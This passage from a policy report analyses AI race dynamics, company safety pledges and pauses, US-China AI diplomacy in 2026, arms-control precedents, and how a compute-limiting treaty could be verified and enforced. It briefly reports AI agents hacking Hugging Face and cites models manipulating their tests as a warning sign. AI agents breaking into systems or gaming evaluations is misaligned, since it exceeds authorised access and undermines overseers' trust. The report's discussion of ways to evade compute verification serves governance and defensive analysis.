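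| Winning may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Cooperation has large benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 33% |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the numbers matters, so the 33 per cent is not an estimate. But the table shows which steps affect the result most.

Winning the AI race may not bring dominance, for several reasons. A country with very advanced AI might easily defeat one with today's AI, but not one whose AI is only slightly behind its own. If capability came in numbered levels, a country at level 30 might need its rivals to be stuck at level 15 to dominate them. Rivals could also catch up by stealing the leader's model. On a five-level scale of cybersecurity, where the top level stops the best-resourced states, people generally place AI companies at level two or three. Rivals could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. If AI progress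 became extremely fast, the leader might lose control of its own systems, and then no developer or state would be dominant, though the AI might be.

These doubts are reasonable, but some are hardly comforting. A missile strike on a data centre would prevent dominance while starting the kind of war that makes racing dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that none of their reasons is conclusive, since AI might improve its owners' cyber defences and better algorithms might widen a lead.

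Even if they are right, the third row shows that doubts about dominance are not enough to make restraint attractive. When T equals R, a country that races loses nothing if its rival holds back and gains something if its rival races, so it should race unless it is certain that the rival will hold back. This changes only in the last step, which assumes that cooperation will bring large benefits. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open how likely that is.

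States could also try to slow rivals without an agreement. Under "mutual assured AI malfunction", proposed by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, each state would sabotage any project that came too close to superintelligence, and because every state would know this, none would try. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could buy time but are unsure whether it is wise. If cyberattacks stopped working, only missiles would be left, and a state might fire them at a data centre on a mistaken suspicion. Better algorithms would also eventually let states do without large data centres, which are easy to target.

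Their final objection is that racing can be a self-fulfilling prophecy, because a country that races persuades its rivals that they must race too. In 2025 they did not think an AGI race had begun, because governments were investing little in frontier models, researchers still moved between companies and countries, and many developers published their best models. They take no position on what a country should do if it is certain its rival will race regardless.

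### Is the race inescapable?

Dasdan argues that when five conditions hold, everyone races, and only a radical change in the situation can stop them. The conditions are that there are several independent actors; that each can choose restraint or racing, and racing harms the others; that each does better by racing, whatever the others do; that everyone would be better off if all held back than if all raced; and that there is no effective way to enforce an agreement.

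That conclusion follows easily, because the first four conditions describe a prisoner's dilemma with more than two players. Dasdan also claims that all five conditions are necessary, which is too strong. If one of two rivals is determined to race whatever happens, the other has to race as well, even if it would gladly have held back had its rival done the same. Bank runs, one of the paper's own examples, fail the third condition, since a depositor who expects everyone else to leave their money in the bank has no reason to withdraw.

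It is unclear whether racing is the dominant strategy in AI. Dasdan says that a company that races while its rivals hold back gains a decisive advantage, but also argues that the winner of a race will probably deploy an unsafe system, so winning has negative value even for the winner. If so, a company has much less reason to race when nobody else is racing, unless being the only one racing lets it be far more careful. Dasdan's main empirical example is the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from dozens of drones to thousands a month within two years. However, countries already at war have little reason to restrain themselves, so the example is weak evidence about rivals at peace. The source is a preliminary, single-author working paper written with AI assistance.

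In December 2025, Dasdan's paper described voluntary pauses as failing to materialise, citing the 2023 open letter, which called for a pause but did not produce one. OpenAI then paused within eight months of the paper's publication.

### What the companies have done

The companies' written rules mostly support the race model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out which capabilities the company considers dangerous and what safeguards they require. In announcing it, OpenAI said that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this line. Rodriguez's version of the rule, "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well", is harsher than the original. OpenAI attached four conditions: it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly,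 judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

In a stag hunt, one would expect a company to promise caution for as long as others are cautious. A company in a true prisoner's dilemma would have no use for such a clause, because it would never have held back in the first place. But several companies with similar clauses could relax their precautions in response to one another, each reasoning that its own small step adds little to the risk.

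In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* describes a similar result for teams that know each other's capabilities. The leading team takes only as many precautions as its lead allows, and none if it has no lead.

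In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models it was preparing to release, after its agents hacked Hugging Face and it saw signs that Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI also postponed its largest planned reinforcement learning run and suspended much of its research on Astra and on cybersecurity until the work met a tougher security standard. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said that the affected teams would have to wait "as long as it takes", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of the company's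 new monitoring at about 20 per cent of compute.

These decisions count against a pure race model, in which no company ever stops alone. They count less against the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which competing teams usually keep some safety, but less than they would like. OpenAI also had selfish reasons to pause, since agents that break into other companies create legal and commercial problems for their operator. It had also promised in its 2025 framework to halt development of any model with "Critical" capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached that level in cybersecurity, and OpenAI began releasing Astra that same month. The pauses therefore show that a leading company will accept a delay of weeks after a serious scare. No leading company has yet faced the much harder decision of whether to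 accept a year's delay while rivals catch up.

OpenAI does not seem to think that companies should rely on pausing alone. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, reports that the company said its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI wants shared limits that no developer may pass until it shows that its safeguards work. The proposal does not specify where the first limit would be or what would count as passing the check.

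In September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a safety framework for several weeks, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). He gave no details of the framework. He thought the companies did not need the antitrust waiver Amodei wanted. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, objected that calls for stricter safety could help the leading companies stay ahead by letting them set the rules for everyone else.

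## The argument that rival states will not agree

An agreement among American companies would at least have a government above it that could enforce it. The United States and China have no such authority above them, and many people conclude that the two will never agree to limit AI. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, make the fullest case for this conclusion. In steps, the argument is:

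1. Leading in AI brings military and economic gains too large for a great power to give up.
2. Neither Washington nor Beijing trusts the other to keep a promise about AI.
3. Countries that stayed outside an agreement, or cheated on it, would overtake the countries that kept it.
4. So the rivals will make no meaningful agreement.

Rival states can easily sign agreements that change nothing, so an agreement is "meaningful" only if it stops a government from doing something it would otherwise have done.

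### The gains from leading

McBride and Thierer expect the countries that control AI and its supply chains to gain large strategic advantages, and they compare the contest to the Cold War. American officials talk the same way. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says in a clip played on the Brookings podcast *The Beijing Brief* (2026) that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubted that the winner would dominate, but governments act on what they believe, and these officials seem to believe that the winner would.

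Racing to build superintelligence may not be worthwhile, however large the reward, if it is likely to kill the winner. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that no government that understood the danger of superintelligence would want to build it. North Korea has nuclear weapons but has not used them, because its leaders do not want to die.

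The page contrasts this with a leader who thinks AI has a 95 per cent chance of bringing great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. That leader would take the gamble if they valued the prize at more than a nineteenth of the loss from extinction, since 0.95 × prize would then exceed 0.05 × loss. At even odds, they would have to value the prize more than the loss, and very few leaders would.

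The first premise depends on how dangerous leaders think superintelligence is, and President Trump does not seem very worried. At the November 2026 summit of Asia-Pacific leaders he called the technology "almost completely good", according to VOA. Yudkowsky and Soares's site concedes that leaders may never accept its argument. Its reply describes what well-informed governments would do, and the present ones may act very differently. But governments might not need to be fully convinced. If they think a race is dangerous enough to prefer joint restraint, the obstacle is that each may doubt the other will hold back.

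### Agreement without trust

Shlomit Wagman chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, the international body against money laundering. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that an agreement between the two governments can work even though they do not trust each other, if each side would probably catch the other cheating and could punish it.

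She proposes that the two governments agree in advance on warning signs, and on which kinds of development must slow or stop when the signs appear. The signs could include AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research, models trying harder to manipulate their tests, a sharp rise in biological or cyber capabilities, or an unusual jump in a developer's use of compute.

McBride and Thierer ask who would decide what "safe" or "fair" AI means when people within a single country cannot agree on it. Wagman's agreement would avoid this objection. It would not need a shared view of privacy, censorship or fairness, because neither government wants to lose control of its own systems.

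The warning signs are matters of degree, though, so someone has to set a threshold. The country in the lead will want it just beyond what it has already built, and the country behind will want room to catch up. McBride and Thierer also doubt that states would give each other enough access to models and code to check compliance.

### Countries outside an agreement

An agreement without China would fail from the start. The premise about non-signatories is more useful when applied to countries other than China and the United States. The Korea Times roughly estimates that those two together have about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, so another country would find it very hard to overtake them soon with the remainder.

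McBride and Thierer reply that the cost of building advanced AI is changing rapidly. Any given level of capability gets cheaper to reach, but overtaking the leaders means reaching a level nobody has reached before. Under pacing, the frontier would keep advancing while outsiders tried to catch up. If development halted for a long time, falling costs would eventually bring the frontier within reach of many countries. The premise that outsiders could overtake the leaders is therefore weak over a year or two and much stronger over decades.

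Yudkowsky and Soares propose a harsher answer on their site. The great powers would tell any country that refused to join that they regarded an attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their lives, and they would use military force if it went ahead. That might deter a small country, but it would hardly work against a nuclear power.

### Four arms-control precedents

McBride and Thierer say that nations cheat on their commitments when their security or prosperity is at stake. The United States and the Soviet Union trusted each other very little during the Cold War, so their attempts to limit weapons are a reasonable test of this claim.

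In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for an international authority that would own or control all dangerous atomic activity, starting with the uranium mines. The authority could inspect any country, and no member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto.

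The order of the steps was a large part of the problem. Under the American proposal, the Baruch Plan, Moscow would have stopped work on a bomb while Washington kept its monopoly, possibly for years. Under the Soviet plan, Washington would have disarmed before it knew whether anyone else was complying. Stalin also wanted his own bomb and did not want inspectors. The Baruch Plan was never adopted, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

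The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed on the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963 by settling for less than a complete ban on nuclear tests. They had been discussing a complete ban since 1958 but could not agree on inspections of suspected underground explosions. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year, and the Soviet Union would accept two or three. The treaty therefore left out underground tests and banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect with its own instruments.

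The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments and fallout from nuclear tests had alarmed the public. France and China refused to sign, and China tested its first bomb a year later, but the treaty held. It did little to slow the arms race, because the superpowers went on testing underground.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five countries keep nuclear weapons. The others agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five would work towards disarmament. The United States and the Soviet Union could agree on this because the treaty mainly restrained other countries, many of which already had a superpower's protection.

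India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left and built a bomb. Still, only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, while President Kennedy feared there might be as many as 25 by the 1970s. The treaty and the alliances both deserve some of the credit. Yudkowsky and Soares's site cites the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent for enforcement, but that was one government's decision, and the treaty does not authorise anyone to bomb a violator.

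The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned biological weapons but included no inspections. The United States found it easy to sign, having given up its own biological weapons in 1969 because they added little to its nuclear arsenal. The Soviet Union also signed, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which the Soviet government blamed on contaminated meat. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

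McBride and Thierer are right about the Soviet biologists. But the superpowers were just as hostile to each other when they kept the test ban, so distrust alone does not determine whether an agreement will work. It mattered more whether each side could see what the other was doing, and whether the treaty left the balance of power between them roughly unchanged.

### Where AI differs

Commercial value is the biggest difference between AI and nuclear or biological weapons. Nuclear tests and anthrax bombs had no commercial value. Nuclear power did, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty dealt with it by promising access to reactors while banning bombs. In AI, the profitable product and the dangerous one are often the same model. For example, a model that is better at finding software flaws is more useful both to banks fixing them and to hackers exploiting them. A limit on frontier training would therefore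 cost some of the world's most valuable companies a great deal of money, and they would lobby against it.

Something similar has happened with biological weapons. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because it feared that inspections would expose its biotechnology industry's secrets.

McBride and Thierer add that the nuclear treaties had a clear goal and that many components of nuclear weapons were scarce, expensive or hard to move. The danger was also obvious after Hiroshima. The swarm that attacked Hugging Face was a much milder warning, and people still disagree about whether superintelligence would be dangerous at all.

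But some differences make agreement easier to reach on AI than on nuclear weapons. Two countries have most of the compute. A government that loses control of its AI also becomes one of the victims, whereas a government that builds a bomb controls it.

If commercial value is the main obstacle, rival states should agree most easily about uses of AI that nobody sells, such as designing biological weapons or launching nuclear ones, and least easily about automated AI research, where the money and the danger are both greatest. Diplomacy in 2026 has roughly followed this pattern.

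### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In May 2026 the United States and China were already discussing guardrails for the most powerful models. According to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did not think the talks would be happening if China were in the lead. The American side was willing to talk because it was ahead, which counts against the hope that a rough balance will bring agreement.

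On 24 September, during Xi Jinping's visit to the White House, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). But The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi used the visit to urge AI safeguards while Trump resisted curbs.

The White House then announced that the two governments would hold a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, with the next meeting by November. They would also open a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to report. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in June 1963, weeks before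 they agreed on the test ban, so such a channel can come before a larger agreement. However, the Cuban missile crisis had prompted both, and nothing as frightening has happened with AI yet.

Bessent gave the fullest account of American aims in a speech on 10 November. He said the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese customers' remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

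Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), an article in Chinese state media, reports that Xi called for closer coordination on safety risks so that AI always stays under human control. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not launch major military action by itself (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

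VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments would still have to decide which operations are "major" and how much a human must do. The 2026 understanding covers much more than the one President Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, but it is less well documented. They had agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put that in their published accounts.

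Trump also announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails", but did not say what the guardrails would be or when negotiations would start, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The presidents were next due to meet in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

Neither the United States nor China has announced a limit on training run size, model capabilities or automated AI research, or offered the other a right to inspect its developers. Trump said in November that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", and Bessent said that American companies must keep their lead. China has not accepted the American chip controls, and Xi has called for human control without naming any limit on Chinese developers.

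The sceptics are right that there is no meaningful agreement so far, except perhaps on military decisions, where nobody outside the two governments can tell. Their claim that there never will be one is weaker, because within eight weeks Trump went from leaving AI where it is to promising joint guardrails.

### What other countries could do

Other countries can act without waiting for the United States and China. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr that India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and members of the European Union open their combined market only to AI companies that test their models before release and accept independent audits. Together these countries produce more than a quarter of the world's output, so a company would have a commercial reason to comply even if its own government did not require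 it to. LaForge and Orr want them to prepare a common position for the Geneva AI summit in June 2027.

The proposal is attractive because it uses AI's commercial value, which is elsewhere the main obstacle, as a source of pressure. But a company can refuse to sell, and McBride and Thierer note that many companies have already kept models out of the European Union because of its rules. The tests would also miss any model that a company uses only to speed up its own research. Washington might retaliate. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic in June showed how quickly it can cut foreigners off from American models, and countries that rely on those models may not want to risk losing them.

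### Slowing down alone

Even if the rivals never agree, the United States could slow down by itself. The usual objection is that China would continue at the same speed and take the lead. A December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk disputes this, because much of China's progress seems to depend on American progress.

It compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader to avoid the wind. Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American models (distillation), copy techniques that others have already proved, and buy datasets and training tasks a few months late at a much lower price. If the leading developers slow down, Chinese developers have less to copy.

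Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index of capability. On that index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by 7 months on average since 2023, with gaps between 4 and 14 months. ChinaTalk would add about 2 months to the gap, because American companies often wait a while before releasing their best models.

The think tank IFP started from compute instead. It estimates that the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese rivals, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. It then used the limited evidence on distillation, including DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model, to estimate that distillation reduces that lead by about 6.5 months. That leaves a lead of about 6.5 months, close to what Epoch AI observed.

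ChinaTalk considers two ways of slowing down. The government could restrict what developers use, such as compute or AI research assistants. This would cost some of the lead but probably not all of it, because each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute used for the last one. IFP's figures allow a rough illustration. If the lead grows with the logarithm of the compute advantage, then 16 times as much compute is four doublings, and each doubling is worth 3.25 months. The effect of a cut then depends on whether distillation recovers a fixed share of the lead or a fixed number of months:

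| American compute advantage | Lead from compute alone | Lead if distillation recovers half | Lead if distillation recovers 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 8 times | 9.8 months | 4.9 months | 3.3 months |
| 4 times | 6.5 months | 3.3 months | None |

Giving up half of American compute would shorten the American lead by 1.6 to 3.3 months, while giving up three-quarters might eliminate it. A permanently slower pace would keep shrinking the lead. If American developers moved at half speed while China's own progress, apart from distillation, stayed the same, a 6.5-month lead would last 13 months, assuming distillation recovered a fixed number of months. It would last 26 months if distillation always closed half of the gap, because slower American progress would also leave China less to copy.

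The other option is to make companies hold back new models longer for testing. If American companies waited an extra six months, Chinese developers would also have to wait six months longer to learn from each model, so ChinaTalk expects the true gap between them to stay about the same or even widen. But the delay would not slow capability gains inside the companies. It would do little about automated research, and it would leave the best models with the people who built them.

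### How solid the estimates are

The newest models in Epoch AI's comparison date from December 2025, and the gap may have narrowed since. In another analysis, Epoch AI found that from January 2026 the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by only four months. The strongest open-weight model is probably Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot claims that K3 matches the best American models, but the Council on Foreign Relations cites a joint American and British government assessment that puts it about six months behind in cyber capabilities. Rogelberg (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index found the gap in chatbot performance nearly closed, based partly on Arena scores, which come from users voting for the answer they prefer. Users may not notice the difference between two good answers even when one model is much better at long, difficult tasks.

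The compute advantage is also uncertain. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates it at about five times rather than 16, and expects China to be three to six months behind. Both ratios may be right, since IFP compares leading developers and the AI Futures Project compares countries. But if five were the better figure for this purpose, the formula behind the table would give a lead of about 7.5 months from compute alone. That is close to the gap Epoch AI observed, so there would be little difference for distillation to explain, and slowing down in America would not do much to slow China.

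Nobody has measured directly how much distillation matters, and War on the Rocks describes separating its effect from other causes as "a complex exercise". Brookings argues that distillation can improve a model only so far and that Chinese researchers have made innovations of their own. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, thinks distillation matters a lot, because once one Chinese developer has copied an American model's abilities, others can copy them from that developer.

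American companies are also trying to stop distillation. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says its new safeguards have reduced the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. Hiding a model's reasoning works less well for programming, where the customer has to see the code and can run it to test it. If the safeguards succeeded, the American lead might grow towards IFP's 13 months. That would leave more room to slow down, but slowing down would no longer hold China back in the same way.

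In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 distinguishes two gaps between America and China. The backward-looking gap is how long ago America was where China is now, and the forward-looking gap is how long China will need to get to where America is now. Epoch AI measured the backward-looking gap, but a government thinking of slowing down needs to know the forward-looking one. Chip shortages could make that gap longer. Epoch AI points to export controls on chipmaking equipment and to unreliable software for Chinese chips.

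This uncertainty is not a reason to reject ordinary safety rules, which would set the United States back much less than a slowdown would. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that safety advocates' concrete demands would shift the race by perhaps 1 or 2 per cent. The estimates suggest that the United States could slow down alone for some months without losing its lead, but they do not support a delay of several years.

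Anthropic believes that tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, both of which would benefit the company, could secure the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. But with a two-year lead, the United States would be asking China to accept limits while China was far behind, much as Baruch asked the Soviet Union to do in 1946.

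## The argument that an agreement could not be checked or enforced

An AI agreement could turn out like the test ban or like the ban on biological weapons, depending on how well each side could check the other. McBride and Thierer doubt that states would allow enough access for such checks, and a government that caught another cheating might have no way to stop it short of war.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, splits verification into two tasks: confirming that a state's declared chips are doing what the state claims, and confirming that it has no large collection of undeclared chips. If an agreement also restricted research, someone would have to check what AI researchers are working on, which is much harder to see than a data centre.

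### The MIRI draft

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published the full text of a possible agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence until it is safe to continue, which could take decades. The paper acknowledges that the political will for this does not exist yet.

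Nobody could train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre, who would check that the developer used only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 developers had built between 50 and 100 models using more than 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they propose limiting the size of the training run instead, with a wide margin for error.

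### Finding the chips

Any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a declared site that inspectors could visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. States would have 120 days to list these clusters and gather them into declared sites. After that, they would need approval to move or destroy chips.

New chips are the easier part to monitor. Besides TSMC, the supply chain depends on Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, and on the two or three companies that dominate the special memory they need. Inspectors could count chips as they left a small number of factories, though this will probably get harder as China builds its own supply chain.

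Existing chips are more of a problem. Governments could trace them through sales records, electricity use, satellite images and interviews with the technicians who build data centres. A government can force its own companies to report their chips, but its rival has to worry that the government itself is hiding some. How worried the rival should be depends on how many chips the government could hide and what it could do with them.

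Scher and colleagues give rough judgements of how hard it is to find sites of different sizes. The table adds how long each site would take to train a model, assuming, as they do, that the chips use a low-precision number format and run at half speed. The last column uses the illustrative frontier run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP from the start of the report.

| Chips at one site (H100-equivalents) | How hard to find | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 3 × 10^26 FLOP |
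|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | 5 weeks |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours | 1 year |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 10 years |
| 100 | Perhaps quite difficult | 4 months | 96 years |
| 16 | Difficult | 2 years | 600 years |

A secret site with 1,000 chips could break the 10^24 limit in under two weeks, so inspectors would probably miss some violations. But the same site would need ten years to match a frontier run, because the limit is set far below that scale. This margin would shrink as better algorithms reduced the compute needed to match a frontier model, which is why the draft also restricts research.

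A state could also spread a training run over many small sites, though this is difficult with current methods because training normally needs very fast connections between chips. The draft treats chips as a single cluster if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits per second, and it restricts research into training methods that could work with slower links.

The evidence on detection is thin. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification and enforcement methods, the figure of 10,000 chips rests on a single open analysis. That analysis shows that detection is possible at that scale, but not how small a site would have to be to escape notice. The survey also lists active concealment, which a cheating state would attempt, as an under-investigated problem.

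### Watching what the chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to find out what the chips are computing. They could measure power use and heat, install tamper-proof cameras, or rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. Training a model takes much faster connections between chips than running one does, so restricting a data centre to slow connections could prevent it from training models while still letting it serve customers. The owner would have to switch off any chips whose work inspectors could not identify.

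Inspectors already do similar work in other industries. The International Atomic Energy Agency has over 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could weigh and sometimes X-ray large vehicles leaving certain factories.

Baker and colleagues describe six methods, each of which could in principle be enough by itself if a state implemented it fully. They drew on existing research and interviews with 18 experts.

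| Method | What it could reveal | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation | Ready, but needs someone who knows and is willing to talk |
| Interviews with staff | Any violation, through inconsistent answers | Has precedents, but some people lie well |
| National intelligence agencies | Any violation | In use, but outsiders cannot easily confirm what they find |
| Devices that read data passing between chips | Whether the chips are doing the declared work | Needs research; could fit existing chips |
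| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Needs research and trusted computers to rerun the work |
| Security features inside chips | A detailed record of each chip's work | Some exist, but insecure chips may need replacing |

The verification methods that depend on people are closest to ready. Baker and colleagues expect that a state could get around the technical methods until research has advanced substantially. They found a plausible way to deal with every problem they identified, but many of the technologies involved have not yet been built or stress-tested.

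Other assessments mostly agree. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that many of the ideal methods are not yet feasible, but that physical access, such as inspections of data centres, can often replace them. A year later, Scher and colleagues cited an estimate that chips secure enough for remote monitoring would take two to five years to develop. The estimate was already more than a year old, but they knew of no significant progress since, so an agreement signed soon would need on-site inspectors.

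Those inspectors might also be spies. Military and intelligence agencies have data centres they do not want foreigners to enter, and an AI company's models are worth stealing. The MIRI draft would let sensitive sites rely more on automated checks and admit fewer foreign inspectors. This is sensible, but it weakens the checks at the sites where a government would be most likely to hide something.

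The draft is also out of date in one important respect. Scher and colleagues wrote that the AI of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. By OpenAI's account, its agents now do more work than its researchers. Inspectors would therefore have to check what existing models are being used for, as well as whether anyone is training a new one. Scher and colleagues expected this to require more invasive controls and thought it might even become impossible.

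### Checking research

The draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, and research into better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research, but they think a limit on compute would fail without such restrictions. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed for a given capability about sevenfold. Another invention like that might arrive with little warning.

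This can be checked only because few people can do such research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. American and Chinese officials could interview these people, monitor who employs them and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers and their families would receive asylum. Offering researchers an incentive also has a precedent. From 1994, the International Science and Technology Center helped keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work.

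These measures would probably detect a programme with hundreds of staff. They would be much less likely to detect a few people with ordinary computers and an unusual idea, as Scher and colleagues concede. Satellites cannot detect a discovery that someone keeps secret. Governments could also misuse a system for tracking researchers, though Scher and colleagues think the current race carries more risk of authoritarianism than their agreement would.

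Automation could weaken the checks further, because the methods that are ready today all depend on people who might disclose violations. If AI systems replaced those people, officials could not encourage disclosure by offering asylum.

These gaps are hard to judge from public sources. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that research on verification could guide evaders, which is a good reason not to publish all of it.

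### What happens after a violation

Under the MIRI draft, a state accused of cheating by another state would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The coalition's council could then order a challenge inspection, and the accused state would have to open the site within 24 hours.

But the council would have to agree unanimously, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version of the text from If Anyone Builds It, avoids this with a council of 15 that approves inspections by majority vote. Even with a veto, refusing an inspection would be risky. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, and the MIRI draft leaves both countries free to gather intelligence and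 act on it.

The penalties would start with extra monitoring, sanctions and visa bans. If those failed and there was credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence, any member could sabotage the project, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. The attacking member would have to publish its reasons and stop once the threat ended. The other members would agree in advance not to treat the attack as an act of aggression.

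This might work against a small country, but it is hard to believe that China would accept an American strike on a Chinese data centre as lawful enforcement, or that America would accept a Chinese one. A state may also leave the agreement after 12 months' notice, but only if it first gives up or disables its AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a superpower would have much less to fear from them. *How to Catch a GPU* ends its analysis at detection and leaves open what response would deter violations. Between the United States and China, the most believable punishment is that the other side would start racing too.

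### How good the checks have to be

That punishment can be enough, and the checks do not have to be close to perfect. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and undetected cheating is worth 12. If the other side discovers the cheating, both race and get 3. Let p be the chance of detection. Cheating is then worth 12(1 − p) + 3p on average, which equals 12 − 9p. Restraint pays at least as well when:

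10 ≥ 12 − 9p, or p ≥ 2/9

So a detection chance of about 22 per cent would deter a government with these payoffs, even though inspectors would miss more than three out of every four secret projects. Combining several weak methods also raises the chance of detection. If each of six methods had only a 5 per cent chance of detecting a violation, and their failures were independent, at least one would detect it 26 per cent of the time.

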